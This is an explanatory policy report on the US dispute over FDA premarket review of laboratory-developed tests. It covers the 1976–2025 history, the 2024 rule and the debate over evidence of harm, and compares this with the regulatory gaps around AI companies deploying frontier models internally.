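# What Disputes over Laboratory-Developed Tests Suggest about Overseeing Internal Use of Frontier AI

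## What are laboratory-developed tests and internally deployed AI models?

A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a diagnostic test that a single certified laboratory designs, makes and uses itself, rather than selling it as a kit. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Rules FDA Lacks Authority to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025) gives examples that include some COVID-19 tests, genomic testing for cancer and most newborn screening. For almost fifty years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let laboratories use most LDTs on patients without premarket review, in which a regulator examines evidence that a product is safe and effective before it can be used or sold. Test kits generally did need this review. The FDA issued a rule to end the exemption in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and the agency did not appeal.

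In a superficially similar way, AI companies now use their most capable models internally before release, and some of those models may never go on sale. Many AI rules apply only once a product reaches the market.

Laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) are often not the small, local operations their name suggests. Some laboratory corporations run very large volumes of tests at one site on samples from patients all over the country, selling the results but not the tests themselves. *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Papagiannopoulos's commentary on the court case, repeats the FDA's estimate that 1,181 laboratories offered 79,114 LDTs, with about 10,013 new ones arriving each year. These figures are less exact than they look. In the preamble to *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the rule that the court later threw out, the FDA conceded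 that nobody has a reliable inventory of the diagnostic tests on the market. It also complained that some firms use the LDT label for tests that more than one laboratory helped design, make or run.

### Two ways for a test to be wrong

Analytical validity is how accurately and consistently a test measures its target. Clinical validity is how well the result identifies or predicts the patient's condition. A test can have analytical validity without clinical validity.

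Suppose a protein in the blood tends to rise early in some disease, and a test detects raised levels of it without error. Of 1,000 people who take the test, 10 have the disease. The protein is raised in 8 of those 10, and also in 198 of the 990 people without the disease, perhaps because ordinary infections raise it too. The test correctly reports all 206 raised levels, so its analytical validity is perfect. But only 8 of the 206 people with a positive result, about 4 percent, have the disease, and 2 people who have it get a negative result.

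The wrong results come from the imperfect link between the protein and the disease. The instrument made no errors, so a better one would not help. *A proposal of a new evaluation framework towards implementation of genetic tests* divides clinical validity into two parts: the evidence that the marker is associated with the disease, and how well the test distinguishes sick people from healthy ones. Doctors measure the second part by sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive, here 8 in 10) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative, here 792 in 990, also 80 percent). The share of positive results that are right also depends on who takes the test. In a specialist clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the same test would give 80 true positives and 180 false ones, so about 31 percent of positives would be right.

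A laboratory can find out whether its test measures the protein properly by running it on samples of known content. To learn anything about the 4 percent or the 31 percent, it needs data on patients, its own or someone else's.

### The two regulators

Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, the FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices must meet general requirements, such as registration and labelling, but their makers can usually sell them without prior review. For class II, the maker normally files a premarket notification, which usually has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The FDA has long maintained that LDTs are devices like any other diagnostic test. But it exercised enforcement discretion, choosing not to enforce requirements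 that it said applied, because it reasoned that the in-house tests of the 1970s were mostly simple and local.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, certifies laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). A laboratory needs a certificate before it may accept human samples for diagnosis. To keep it, the laboratory must employ qualified staff under a qualified director, run quality controls, admit inspectors and take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside programme sends samples whose correct results are known and compares the laboratory's answers. CMS does not certify individual tests. *FDA and CMS Statement* (Shuren and Hughes, 2024), by officials from both agencies, describes the FDA and CMS programmes as separate in scope and purpose, and says that CMS lacks the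 expertise to assure that tests work. The programmes do overlap slightly, because the CLIA rules require a laboratory to measure how accurate its own tests are.

### One blood sample, two routes

Suppose a doctor draws blood to look for the protein in the example and sends it to a hospital laboratory that has bought a kit for this test.

If the kit falls into class II or III, the FDA will normally have reviewed the maker's evidence for both kinds of validity before the laboratory could buy it. For tests that read a very large number of markers at once, the agency has sometimes accepted evidence on a representative selection. Under the federal regulations collected in the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, the laboratory must then show, before it reports any patient's result, that it can match the maker's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values that the test can report. It must also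 check that the maker's "normal" values suit the patients it serves. On each day that it tests patients, it runs control materials alongside their samples, using two of different concentrations if the test gives a number.

After selling a test kit, the manufacturer must still report malfunctions and injuries to the FDA, which compares reports across products. The agency used these comparisons to find that high doses of biotin, a dietary supplement, were interfering with certain tests from several manufacturers, and its investigation led to the redesign of multiple tests. The investigation would have missed any LDT with the same flaw because the FDA's database did not list LDTs.

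Now suppose that the laboratory has built its own test instead of buying a kit. Its staff chose the protein, assembled the chemicals and decided what level counts as raised. There are no manufacturer's figures to match, so the regulations require the laboratory to establish its own before it reports a result. Besides the figures it would check for a kit, it must establish analytical sensitivity (how little of the protein the test can detect) and analytical specificity (whether other substances in the blood can interfere with it). A laboratory that modifies an FDA-cleared kit has to do the same work. The laboratory director signs the written procedure, and the laboratory runs the sample and sends the result to the doctor.

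At that point, in most of the country, nobody outside the laboratory has looked at the test. *FDA oversight of NSIGHT genomic research* points out that CLIA inspectors review a laboratory's validation work at a routine survey every two years, after testing has started. The daily controls are the same as for a kit, but proficiency testing is patchier. In *LDTs in Flux*, a 2026 discussion among laboratory specialists, Willrich noted that several LDTs have no proficiency programme, so laboratories have to plan other assessments or swap samples with one another.

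All of this concerns how well the laboratory measures the protein. According to *Regulation of laboratory-developed tests and in-house in vitro diagnostic medical devices*, a November 2025 comparison of the US and EU systems, the CLIA survey does not check whether a raised level predicts the disease. New York does require evidence of clinical validity, and its health department runs its own premarket review. Some private accreditation bodies, such as the College of American Pathologists, also require clinical validation. For an LDT, then, the state and the accreditor determine whether any outsider checks that the result predicts the disease. For a class II or III kit, the FDA checks this before the first sale.

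### Frontier models and internal deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year will not qualify for long.

External deployment means making a model available to customers or the public, for example as a chatbot or through an interface that other companies' software can call. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively to the developing organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development, the stage at which a company is building a tool that is not yet operational. An internally deployed system is already performing tasks and producing value, though only for its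 developer.

The word "system" matters in these definitions. A model is, roughly, a trained network. A system is the model together with its instructions, the data it can look up, and its tools and permissions. One model can be part of two different systems at once. The version that customers use has typically been trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits. Staff may have a "helpful-only" version that tries to comply with any request, and they may let it read the company's private code, change experimental code or start training runs for other models. The definition of internal deployment covers the staff version even when the customer version is on sale to the public. It also covers a model that no customer has ever seen.

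### Testing, research and operations

Inside an AI company, "using the model" can mean at least three things.

One thing a developer does with a model internally is test it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes the usual method as running a set of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain, and then analyzing the results. The model is the object of study, so if it writes a faulty program during an evaluation, the testers record the fault as a finding and don't install the program. Testing can still cause harm, because a model under test may have tools that can affect systems outside the test.

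Staff can also use the model as a tool for research and development. The model writes code for an experiment, runs it, and summarises the results. The experiment may well concern the next model. Kwon and Casper report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". An error at this stage spoils a result, or ends up in a later model if nobody catches it.

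Relying on the model for operations is different again, because the company's business depends on what the model produces. The company may ship code the model writes, or use the model to moderate content and analyse customers' data. Elon Musk has announced that Grok, the model made by his company xAI, will read every post and watch every video on the social network X, more than 100 million a day, to decide what to show each user. The model's mistakes can affect people outside the company even if they have no access to it.

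One way to tell the three categories apart is to ask what happens when the model makes a mistake. The same model might answer test questions about biology on Monday, write an experiment on Wednesday, and repair servers that customers depend on on Friday. Only Friday's mistakes would have immediate effects outside the company. In practice the categories overlap, especially at the companies that matter most here, because building the next model is both their research and their main business. The distinction can also affect a company's legal duties, because some AI laws contain a research exemption, which excludes research, testing or development from the law's requirements. Kwon and Casper count the unclear boundary between exempt research and everyday internal use among the main gaps in those laws.

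### The shared question

Laboratories that develop their own tests and AI companies that deploy their models internally both make a product and then use it themselves. In both cases, the question is whether they should be exempt from the external oversight that applies when a maker sells its product. External oversight means checks by a body outside the company that has legal powers or independent access to evidence. It does not include a laboratory director's signature or a review by an AI company's own safety team, however careful they are.

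A search of the literature found no earlier comparison between laboratory-developed tests and frontier AI. The closest published work is by Stix and colleagues, who looked for precedents in other industries where developing or using a product in-house can be dangerous. They considered biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, research on nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft, new drugs and new medical devices, but not laboratory-developed tests. They focused mostly on biological agents, chemicals and pesticides because they judged these closest to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

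## How did in-house tests stay outside premarket review for almost fifty years?

The FDA left laboratories' own tests alone when it began to apply the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, although Congress never voted to exempt them. In the preamble to its 2024 rule, the FDA wrote that its enforcement discretion "developed as a matter of practice". Laboratories offering most LDTs did not have to register with the agency, list their tests, report injuries, follow its manufacturing standards or submit evidence for premarket review. Because this exemption was a practice rather than a rule, it had no written criteria for which tests qualified and no end date.

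The FDA and its opponents disagree about when the agency first claimed power over LDTs. According to Papagiannopoulos, the government told the Texas court that the FDA had claimed this power continuously since 1977, but the court found no such claim before 1992. In its October 2023 proposal for the rule (Federal Register, 2023), the FDA reviewed its past statements, starting with one from 1997.

### The conditions behind the exemption

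The FDA has since explained that leaving LDTs alone seemed safe in 1976 partly because laboratories made them in small volumes for local patients. Most were for rare diseases or other local needs, or closely resembled well-understood standard tests. Specialist staff ran them by hand, using components that suppliers could lawfully sell for clinical use. A doctor or pathologist at the institution responsible for the patient interpreted and used the results.

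The agency gave this account while arguing that the conditions no longer held, so it may be neater than the reasoning of the 1970s. Still, it makes sense as an argument about risk. Small volumes limited how many people a bad test could reach, and a doctor working nearby might notice a wrong result. The FDA's exceptions fit the same reasoning. It never extended the exemption to tests that consumers order for themselves, because it had assumed that a health professional would choose the test and explain the result. The exemption also excluded tests for screening donated blood and tests for declared emergencies.

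National laboratory corporations removed the limit on volume by testing mailed-in samples in bulk. Their tests could still count as laboratory-developed, because the definition depends on who designs, makes and uses a test, not on how many patients it reaches. The uses of LDTs changed too, and by 2024 the FDA was describing ones that screen large populations for common diseases, predict a person's risk of future illness, diagnose cancer and heart disease, or guide critical treatment decisions.

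Instruments and software replaced much of the handwork. Some LDTs use an algorithm to turn measurements into a diagnostic score, and the FDA complained in the Federal Register that users learn little about how the algorithm works. Laboratories also came to rely more on equipment that manufacturers had not cleared for clinical use, including instruments sold for research only. The FDA twice warned of security flaws in instruments, partly because laboratories running the research versions might not have known their machines had the same flaws.

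The change that hospital laboratories talk about most is the separation of laboratory and doctor. The medical director of one told the FDA that clinicians asked about 3 to 10 questions a week about results that made no sense. Another director occasionally saw patients whose samples had gone to both the hospital laboratory and an outside one for the same test, often with inconsistent results. The director could get a new sample and compare the result with the patient's symptoms and scans, but the outside laboratory often never heard about the problem and kept offering the test. Commenters like these had a reason to stress the contrast because they wanted lighter rules for hospitals, but the FDA accepted the point and based one of the exemptions in the 2024 rule on it.

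The FDA found that by the 2020s the industry had also come to treat the exemption as an alternative route to market, with companies planning to have tests "launched as LDTs". Some laboratories applied for FDA review, failed to meet the requirements and offered the test anyway. Some firms that were not laboratories claimed a connection to one.

A written exemption might have included a threshold, such as a cap on the number of samples or a requirement that patients be under the care of the laboratory's own hospital. With no threshold, a laboratory could grow from a local service into a national business without the FDA ever having to make a decision.

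### First attempts, 1992 to 1997

The FDA first tried to change course in 1992, in one paragraph of a draft Compliance Policy Guide it circulated, a type of document that explains how the agency intends to enforce the law. The FDA wrote that laboratories had been making "home brew" tests, as LDTs were usually called then, and using them on patients without approval. It said it would treat these tests like any other unapproved device. *Positive Signs*, an MD+DI article for the device industry, attributes the agency's earlier restraint to the fact that laboratories were not shipping finished devices across state lines.

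Laboratories objected immediately. *Citizen Petition* (1992), a formal request for the FDA to do something or refrain from it, argued that the paragraph would have a profound effect on clinical laboratories and conflicted with CLIA, which the government was then putting into force. It asked the FDA not to assert authority over home brews at all, even if the agency also said it had no intention of using that authority.

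The FDA did nearly the opposite. It never finalised the guide and, according to Papagiannopoulos, promised that it had no plans to use its power over home brews routinely. But it still insisted, as the law firm Hogan Lovells describes, that it could regulate them if it wished. Laboratories carried on as before, while the agency claimed an authority it was not using. The same thing happened several more times over the next 25 years.

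In March 1996 the FDA proposed regulating the ingredients of in-house tests instead. Many of these tests depend on an analyte-specific reagent, a substance that recognises the target, such as an antibody that binds to one protein. Laboratories often buy it from a supplier. The FDA (1996) called these reagents the "active ingredients" and said it was not proposing a comprehensive scheme for the finished tests. It worried that unregulated ingredients of unpredictable quality might endanger the public, but it also valued in-house testing as a fast way to provide novel, specialised tests, sometimes for rare diseases.

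The agency left open the possibility of regulating the tests themselves later. It thought further controls might be especially relevant once testing for genes linked to cancer or dementia became more common, and it listed options ranging from full premarket review to third-party evaluation.

The final version, the FDA's *Medical Devices; Classification/Reclassification; Restricted Devices; Analyte Specific Reagents* (1997), restricted how suppliers could sell and distribute the reagents and how laboratories could use them. For the blood-protein test described earlier, these rules would have covered the antibody but would not have shown whether a raised level of the protein means that the patient is ill. In the same document, the FDA stated that laboratories that develop tests are acting as manufacturers of medical devices. So from 1997 at the latest, the FDA had a published legal theory that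 brought LDTs under device law, but its policy was mostly not to apply it.

### From software to a general framework, 2006 to 2017

In 2006 the FDA singled out one type of LDT, in which an algorithm combines several pieces of data into a result for the individual patient. Its draft guidance gave two reasons for concern. Another laboratory could not reproduce the result without the developer's proprietary information, and a well-trained doctor could not interpret it unless the developer explained how the test performed. Partly because of the responses to the draft, the agency decided it should deal with LDTs as a whole.

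The FDA announced that broader effort in June 2010, opened a public docket and held a two-day meeting. A draft took four more years. In 2012, Congress passed a law requiring the agency to give two congressional committees 60 days' notice before issuing any draft or final guidance on LDTs, according to the National Law Review. The agency sent its notice on 31 July 2014 and published two draft documents on 3 October.

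In the main draft, the FDA proposed phasing in requirements over nine years according to risk. The other draft covered reporting injuries and notifying the agency of the tests a laboratory offered. By then, even the definition of an LDT was causing trouble. A single laboratory had to design, make and use an LDT, so tests that a network ran in several of its laboratories did not qualify. When the FDA (2014) asked about these tests in a notice on the drafts, its question was only whether one notification per network would be enough. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2014) quoted the FDA's warning that tests wrongly marketed as LDTs were out of compliance with the law.

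The FDA received more than 300 sets of comments, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. In 2016 the House Appropriations Committee, which helps set the FDA's budget, directed the agency to "suspend further efforts to finalize" the guidance and to work with Congress on legislation. On 13 January 2017, a week before a change of president, the agency published a discussion paper that summarised the comments. The agency said it would not finalise the drafts, so that public discussion could continue and Congress could develop a law.

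### Bills that failed and a memorandum

Members of Congress had already introduced opposing bills on LDTs. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a 2007 bill that would have deemed every LDT a device, and a 2011 bill that would have removed most LDTs from the device definition and given their premarket review to CMS. In 2020 members introduced two more opposing bills. The Verifying Accurate Leading-edge IVCT Development (VALID) Act would have created a new kind of FDA premarket review for these tests, separate from the rules for drugs and for devices. The Verified Innovative Testing in American Laboratories (VITAL) Act would have defined LDTs as professional health care activities, regulated them under CLIA and expressly excluded them from the FDA's statute. Supporters introduced new versions of both in later Congresses, but neither passed.

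Supporters of FDA review needed a new law, or an agency willing to act without one. Laboratories that preferred the existing arrangement needed neither, because a deadlock in Congress left the exemption in place.

The executive branch was divided too. In June 2020 Robert Charrow, general counsel of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, sent the FDA commissioner a memorandum that questioned the agency's authority. He argued that LDTs are clinical laboratory services, not "goods or commodities". In August the department announced that the FDA would not require premarket review of LDTs without notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers public comments before making it final. The department's lawyers changed their advice under the next administration, and in November 2021 Secretary Xavier Becerra withdrew the announcement.

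The FDA then used the formal procedure anyway. It published the proposed rule on 3 October 2023 and received more than 6,500 comments.

### The 2024 rule

The FDA published the final rule on 6 May 2024. Apart from updating a citation, the rule added ten words to the agency's regulations. Since 1973 those regulations had defined in vitro diagnostic products, which test samples taken from the body, as reagents, instruments and systems intended for use in diagnosis. The agency already regarded such products as devices, and it now added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". In the FDA's view, this only made explicit what was already the law. The practical change was in the accompanying policy, which phased out the general exemption in five stages over four years.

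| Start | What the FDA planned to begin enforcing |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reports of injuries and malfunctions, reports of corrections and removals, complaint files |
| May 2026 | Registration and listing, labelling, rules for clinical studies of tests |
| May 2027 | Manufacturing quality standards |
| November 2027 | Premarket review of high-risk tests |
| May 2028 | Premarket review of moderate-risk and low-risk tests that need it |

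The FDA put adverse event reporting first so that it could learn about harmful tests as early as possible. It moved the requirement for complaint files forward to the same date because a laboratory has to investigate complaints to know which ones it must report. Listing came before premarket review so that the agency would know which tests were on the market before applications arrived. The FDA's proposal timed premarket review to coincide with or follow a new round of user fees, which help fund reviews, so that the agency could negotiate review times with the industry. A laboratory that applied by the deadline could keep offering its test while the FDA considered the application.

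The FDA gave this four-year timetable to every test that a qualified laboratory offered as an LDT, including tests that did not meet the definition. Its reason was that not all laboratories had understood how limited the exemption was.

The rule also contained exemptions, which were again enforcement discretion, but this time with stated conditions. The FDA could change these exemptions, and they did not make a test lawful if the test lacked a required authorisation.

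The agency planned to enforce no requirements for a few categories of tests. One was "1976-Type LDTs", which specialist staff perform by hand with lawfully marketed components in a single certified laboratory. Another was tissue-matching tests for transplants. Doctors may have to decide quickly once an organ becomes available, laboratories often modify these tests at short notice, and the transplant networks have their own standards for laboratories. The remaining categories were tests solely for law enforcement and tests within the military and veterans' health systems.

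New York already reviewed LDTs before use, so the FDA intended to skip its own premarket review for tests the state had approved, while still enforcing its other requirements. It estimated that this would save laboratories the cost of a federal application for about 12 percent of tests.

For three more categories, it would waive premarket review and most of the quality standards. One covered certain tests for rare blood-group markers, when used because no alternative could identify compatible blood for a patient.

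Another exemption, for unmet needs, let a laboratory inside a healthcare system offer an LDT to that system's own patients if no available FDA-authorised test met their needs, for example because the authorised test was only for adults and the patient was a child. A lower price or better performance did not count as an unmet need, and the exemption would end once the FDA authorised a suitable test. The laboratory and the treating facility had to have the same corporate owner, because the FDA expected doctors and laboratory staff in one organisation to tell each other about problems. This brought back the old condition that the doctor be in the same institution, which the category for 1976-type tests had left out.

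The third category, tests already on the market when the FDA issued the rule, was much larger. These could stay without premarket review unless the laboratory changed them significantly, for instance by giving a test a new medical use, automating manual steps or adding AI to the algorithm. A test also lost the exemption if a change made it perform worse. The FDA would still collect labels and injury reports for these tests and intended to act against any that raised concerns. Premarket review would reach this part of the market only as laboratories replaced or significantly changed their tests.

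### How delay made change harder

The proposal gave existing tests no such protection. In October 2023 the FDA acknowledged that some tests would have to leave the market, and its preliminary view was that the benefits to public health outweighed any interest in continuing to rely on them. Seven months later it had changed its mind, because commenters had convinced it that many laboratories would drop tests, including good ones, rather than pay for review. The FDA estimated that review and the quality standards together would cost an average of about $3 million a test.

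The agency's examples show how much reliance on LDTs had built up during the years of inaction. Doctors use LDTs to monitor drug levels in transplant patients, who need those measurements for as long as they take the drugs. Some tests for thyroid disease are poorly standardised, so a doctor following a patient over several years needs results from the same test at the same laboratory. Clinics had signed contracts for long-term monitoring, and laboratories had invested on the assumption that the exemption would continue.

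The FDA considered giving laboratories more time, or requiring review only for the high-risk tests among those already in use. It concluded that neither would do enough to keep laboratories from withdrawing tests, since high-risk tests accounted for the largest share of the costs. It saw no way to protect patients who depended on existing tests except to leave most of those tests unreviewed.

The months between the proposal and the final rule added to the problem, because the FDA set the cut-off at the date of the final rule. It chose the later date because patients and doctors might have started relying on new tests in between. At the FDA's estimate of about 10,000 new LDTs a year, that would mean roughly 6,000 more tests.

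Delay may also have reduced the alternatives to LDTs. Manufacturers of test kits have argued that there is little point in paying for FDA review if laboratories can then offer similar tests without it. If this discouraged some of them from developing kits, patients had fewer reviewed tests available, and removing an LDT would do more harm. The FDA found the argument plausible but had no count of the kits that companies had decided not to make.

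The FDA would have faced some obstacles even without the delay. The objection that it had no authority over in-house tests had already been raised in 1992, when the market was presumably much smaller, and an earlier rule would probably have met a lawsuit too. But the objection grew stronger the longer the FDA left the law unenforced, because it sounded stranger to insist that ordinary laboratory work had been unlawful all along. The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade body for laboratories, sued on 29 May 2024, 23 days after the FDA published the rule, and the judge later found it implausible that a whole sector had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years.

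## How much harm have unreviewed tests done, and how good is the evidence?

Unreviewed tests have seriously harmed some patients, but nobody knows how many. The FDA's own estimates reflect how little evidence it had. When it proposed the rule in the Federal Register in October 2023, it estimated that the benefits, including prevented harm to patients, would be worth between $2.67 billion and $86 billion a year. In the final rule, it lowered the range to between $0.99 billion and $11.1 billion. Some of the drop is presumably because it decided to leave existing tests unreviewed, but the top of the new range was still about eleven times the bottom.

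The agency argued that there was "fundamental uncertainty" about whether LDTs give accurate results, not that all of them are bad. It drew on experiments, laboratories' applications for approval and reports about individual patients. Laboratories disputed nearly all of this.

### Nineteen laboratories, one set of samples

In 2016 a group of cancer specialists, laboratories, insurers and companies launched SPOT/Dx, a pilot study that compared LDTs directly with an FDA-approved test, the Praxis Extended RAS Panel. The panel is a companion diagnostic, meaning that it identifies the patients a particular drug might help. It looks for mutations in two genes, KRAS and NRAS, in people with colorectal cancer. The drug, Vectibix, does not work on tumours with these mutations, so a patient could be given an ineffective treatment if a laboratory misses one.

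Pfeifer and colleagues reported the results in *Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance* (2022). They made two kinds of sample. For the "wet" samples, they used gene editing to put mutations into human cells, then preserved the cells in formalin and paraffin, as hospitals do with tumour tissue. The laboratories had to run the whole test on these, from extracting the DNA to reporting the mutations. The "dry" samples were DNA sequence files with mutations added. These files tested only the software that a laboratory uses to interpret its data.

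Nineteen laboratories analysed both kinds. Seven correctly reported every variant (a change in the DNA sequence), three made fewer than five errors, and nine made five or more. The approved test made no errors.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories and runs proficiency testing, had helped organise the pilot. A committee of its members later reanalysed the data in *SPOT/Dx Pilot Reanalysis and College of American Pathologists Proficiency Testing* (Zehir, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) and concluded that the laboratories had performed excellently. The committee adjusted for features of the pilot that it thought had distorted the results, and scored the laboratories as a proficiency programme would. But the number with a perfect score rose only from seven to eight, and four laboratories still made more than five errors.

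The two sides could look at such similar results and disagree because they were counting different things. The FDA counted laboratories, and fewer than half of them got everything right. Zehir and colleagues counted variants, and the laboratories found most of those:

| | Changes to a single DNA letter | Changes to several adjacent letters |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT/Dx pilot, reanalysed | 716 of 740 (96.8%) | 129 of 159 (81.1%) |
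| CAP proficiency testing, 2019–2022 | 2,671 of 2,748 (97.2%) | 1,853 of 2,019 (91.8%) |

Together, the pilot laboratories found 845 of 899 variants, or 94 percent. If the variants were divided equally, each of the 19 laboratories had about 47 to find. A laboratory with a 94 percent chance of finding each one would find all 47 about 5 percent of the time, so we would expect about one perfect score. There were eight, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the laboratories. This supports the FDA's point that an average can hide a poor laboratory, which matters because a patient's treatment usually depends on one test from one laboratory.

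The type of variant also matters. Zehir and colleagues noted that the laboratories did worst on changes to several adjacent DNA letters, and that those in the pilot ranged from rare to never observed in patients. Errors on such rare variants will seldom harm anyone. The FDA answered that the pilot was meant to show whether LDTs could detect the same variants as the approved test, and some could not.

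*Diagnostic Quality Assurance Pilot* (Allen, Aronson and colleagues, 2021), written by members and observers of the pilot's steering committee, gives a milder account than the FDA's. It reports that most of the laboratories matched the approved test, but that accuracy varied at some, by an amount that surprised some of the committee. The dry samples suggested that interpretation software caused several laboratories' errors, on a kind of variant already known to be troublesome.

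Allen and colleagues also note that the laboratories were volunteers, so those that did not volunteer may be worse. They add that the pilot did not require the laboratories to write mock reports for doctors, so it could not show how many errors would have changed a patient's treatment.

Both sides had interests in the result. Amgen, which sells Vectibix, and Illumina, its partner on the approved test, had volunteered that test for the pilot. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) sells the proficiency testing that came out well in the reanalysis. Neal Lindeman, a lead author on the reanalysis, said in a CAP announcement that there was "no meaningful benefit for additional assessment from a third party". That claim goes far beyond what a study of two genes can show. Zehir and colleagues warned against generalising from the pilot to all molecular cancer tests, and their warning applies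 to good results as much as to bad ones.

### What proficiency testing can show

Laboratories' best evidence is their record in proficiency testing, which covers many more results than the pilot. In 2022, laboratories in CAP's programme detected five of the harder KRAS and NRAS variants in 1,161 of 1,193 attempts (97.3 percent). Commenters on the rule sent the FDA seven publications that they said showed LDTs performing at least as well as FDA-authorised tests, and six used proficiency testing data.

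The FDA objected that proficiency testing checks whether a laboratory can get roughly the same answers as its peers with a test it should already have validated, and is not designed to show whether the test itself is valid. The samples are often artificial and easier to test than real ones, and may not go through every step of the procedure. Laboratories follow special instructions and know they are being checked. Results from many laboratories are pooled, so the average can be good even when some of the tests are bad.

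These are reasonable objections, and most of them suggest that proficiency scores make laboratories look better than they are. But the last one does not apply to a score for a single laboratory, and the pilot shared some of the other weaknesses, since it also used artificial samples and its volunteers knew they were in a study.

Several of the studies also tried to compare LDTs with approved tests. *Performance comparison of different analytic methods in proficiency testing for mutations*, by Moncur, Bartley and colleagues, examined methods for testing three cancer genes. The FDA replied that in this study, and in a similar one from 2018, laboratories had modified most of the supposedly approved tests, making them LDTs. It added that tests had been counted as approved if their manufacturer had any approved companion diagnostic. On this account, the studies mainly compared LDTs with other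 LDTs. If the FDA is right, laboratories often modify approved kits, which makes a fair comparison hard even for researchers who want one.

Commenters cited another publication that reported high confidence in US genetic testing for rare diseases. The FDA pointed out that the publication's data came from 2010 to 2012 and covered an older sequencing method.

The seventh publication, Benayed and colleagues' 2019 study, examined lung cancer patients rather than proficiency testing. A cancer centre's LDT detected complex gene rearrangements in 33 patients whom the centre's FDA-authorised test had not identified. Ten of them received a drug aimed at the mutation, and Benayed and colleagues counted eight as having benefited. The FDA recalculated the benefit as 2 of 33, or 6 percent, because it excluded patients whose disease only stayed stable and divided by everyone with a positive result. It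 also noted that FDA-authorised tests could have identified both patients who benefited.

The FDA had a point about stable disease, which can happen without treatment. But dividing by 33 is odd, since the other 23 patients did not get the drug. Two of ten is a fairer figure. The authorised test was not designed to look for these rearrangements, so missing them was not an error. The study showed that an LDT could find rearrangements that one authorised test could not, but it provides little evidence about how accurate LDTs are in general.

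### When most positive results are wrong

Some figures the FDA cited in its proposal sound much worse than anything in SPOT/Dx. A *New York Times* investigation found that positive results from some non-invasive prenatal screening tests were wrong about 85 percent of the time. These tests use fetal DNA in a pregnant person's blood to estimate the risk of genetic abnormalities. A study of early cancer detection tests described an LDT that produced nine false positives for every true positive.

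A test can produce high figures like these without being badly made. As with the blood-protein test described earlier, the rarer the condition, the larger the share of positive results that are false. If a genetic condition affects 1 in 2,000 pregnancies, and a test detects every case and wrongly flags 3 in 1,000 of the others, 86 percent of its positives will be wrong. Commenters raised a similar objection, that the *New York Times* had confused screening with diagnosis. The FDA agreed that the two are different, and that nobody should use a screening result alone to confirm an abnormality.

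The *New York Times* reported that patients and doctors had made decisions from screening results alone because of manufacturers' marketing claims. Even an accurate test can do harm if the laboratory doesn't explain what a positive result means. The FDA's labelling rules would have covered this, but the agency generally did not enforce them for LDTs.

The FDA conceded in its final rule that a study cited in its proposal did not show that LDTs performed worse than FDA-authorised tests. The study, by the patient advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, found substantial variation among laboratories' tests for tumour mutational burden, a measure of how many mutations a tumour has. Doctors use this measure to choose patients for immunotherapy. A commenter had pointed out that the study included two FDA-authorised tests, and claimed that they varied about as much as the LDTs.

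The concession also weakens another of the FDA's examples. Researchers sent identical samples to two laboratories for tumour mutation testing, and the results disagreed more than 70 percent of the time. At least one result was wrong whenever the two contradicted each other, which is alarming for patients. But without comparing two authorised tests, nobody can say how much of the disagreement comes from the lack of FDA review. The FDA also dropped a lung cancer study from its economic analysis after a commenter objected that the study used European LDTs and that a company with an interest in the outcome had funded it.

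A 2016 study of a genetic heart condition found that multiple patients of African American descent had received false positive results because the data linking genetic variants to the disease had included too few African Americans. A commenter argued that an FDA-approved test would have had similar limits. The FDA accepted that the shortage of data may also affect the tests it authorises, but said that there is generally more transparency about the populations in which those tests have been validated.

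### The FDA's list of problem tests

In support of the rule, the FDA filed a memorandum of LDTs that had raised public health concerns. Sorted by the year in which the FDA first identified each concern, the list grows quickly:

| Period | Concerns first identified |
|---|---|
| 2008–2011 | 4 |
| 2012–2015 | 10 |
| 2016–2019 | 15 |
| 2020–2023 | 23 |

The FDA called this a growing trend, but a count can grow because tests are getting worse, because there are more tests, or because the FDA is hearing about more of the bad ones. Nobody knows how many LDTs were in use in each period or what share of the bad ones came to the FDA's attention, so we can't tell these explanations apart. We also can't measure safety by dividing the 52 concerns by the FDA's estimate of about 79,000 LDTs, which gives less than 0.1 percent, because most LDTs never came to the FDA's attention.

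The entries also differ in quality. Some came from complaints and allegations, which the FDA had not confirmed. One informant accused a laboratory of forging results when its blood test for cancer did not work. Others concern 26 tests that laboratories had submitted for FDA authorisation. The FDA said that every one had inadequate evidence for clinical validity or faults in analytical validation that would affect how doctors used it. The agency confirmed that 22 of the 26 came from CLIA-certified laboratories, so certification had not prevented the problems.

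Even these cases can be hard to judge. One company disputed its place on the list. In 2021 it had sought clearance for a test that tracks how much disease remains in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to the FDA, the company supplied no data on interfering substances or on the stability of the chemicals, and checked sample stability with one specimen, though the agency recommended at least ten. Of the three publications the company offered as clinical evidence, one was a feasibility study, one used a different version of the test and one concerned a different disease.

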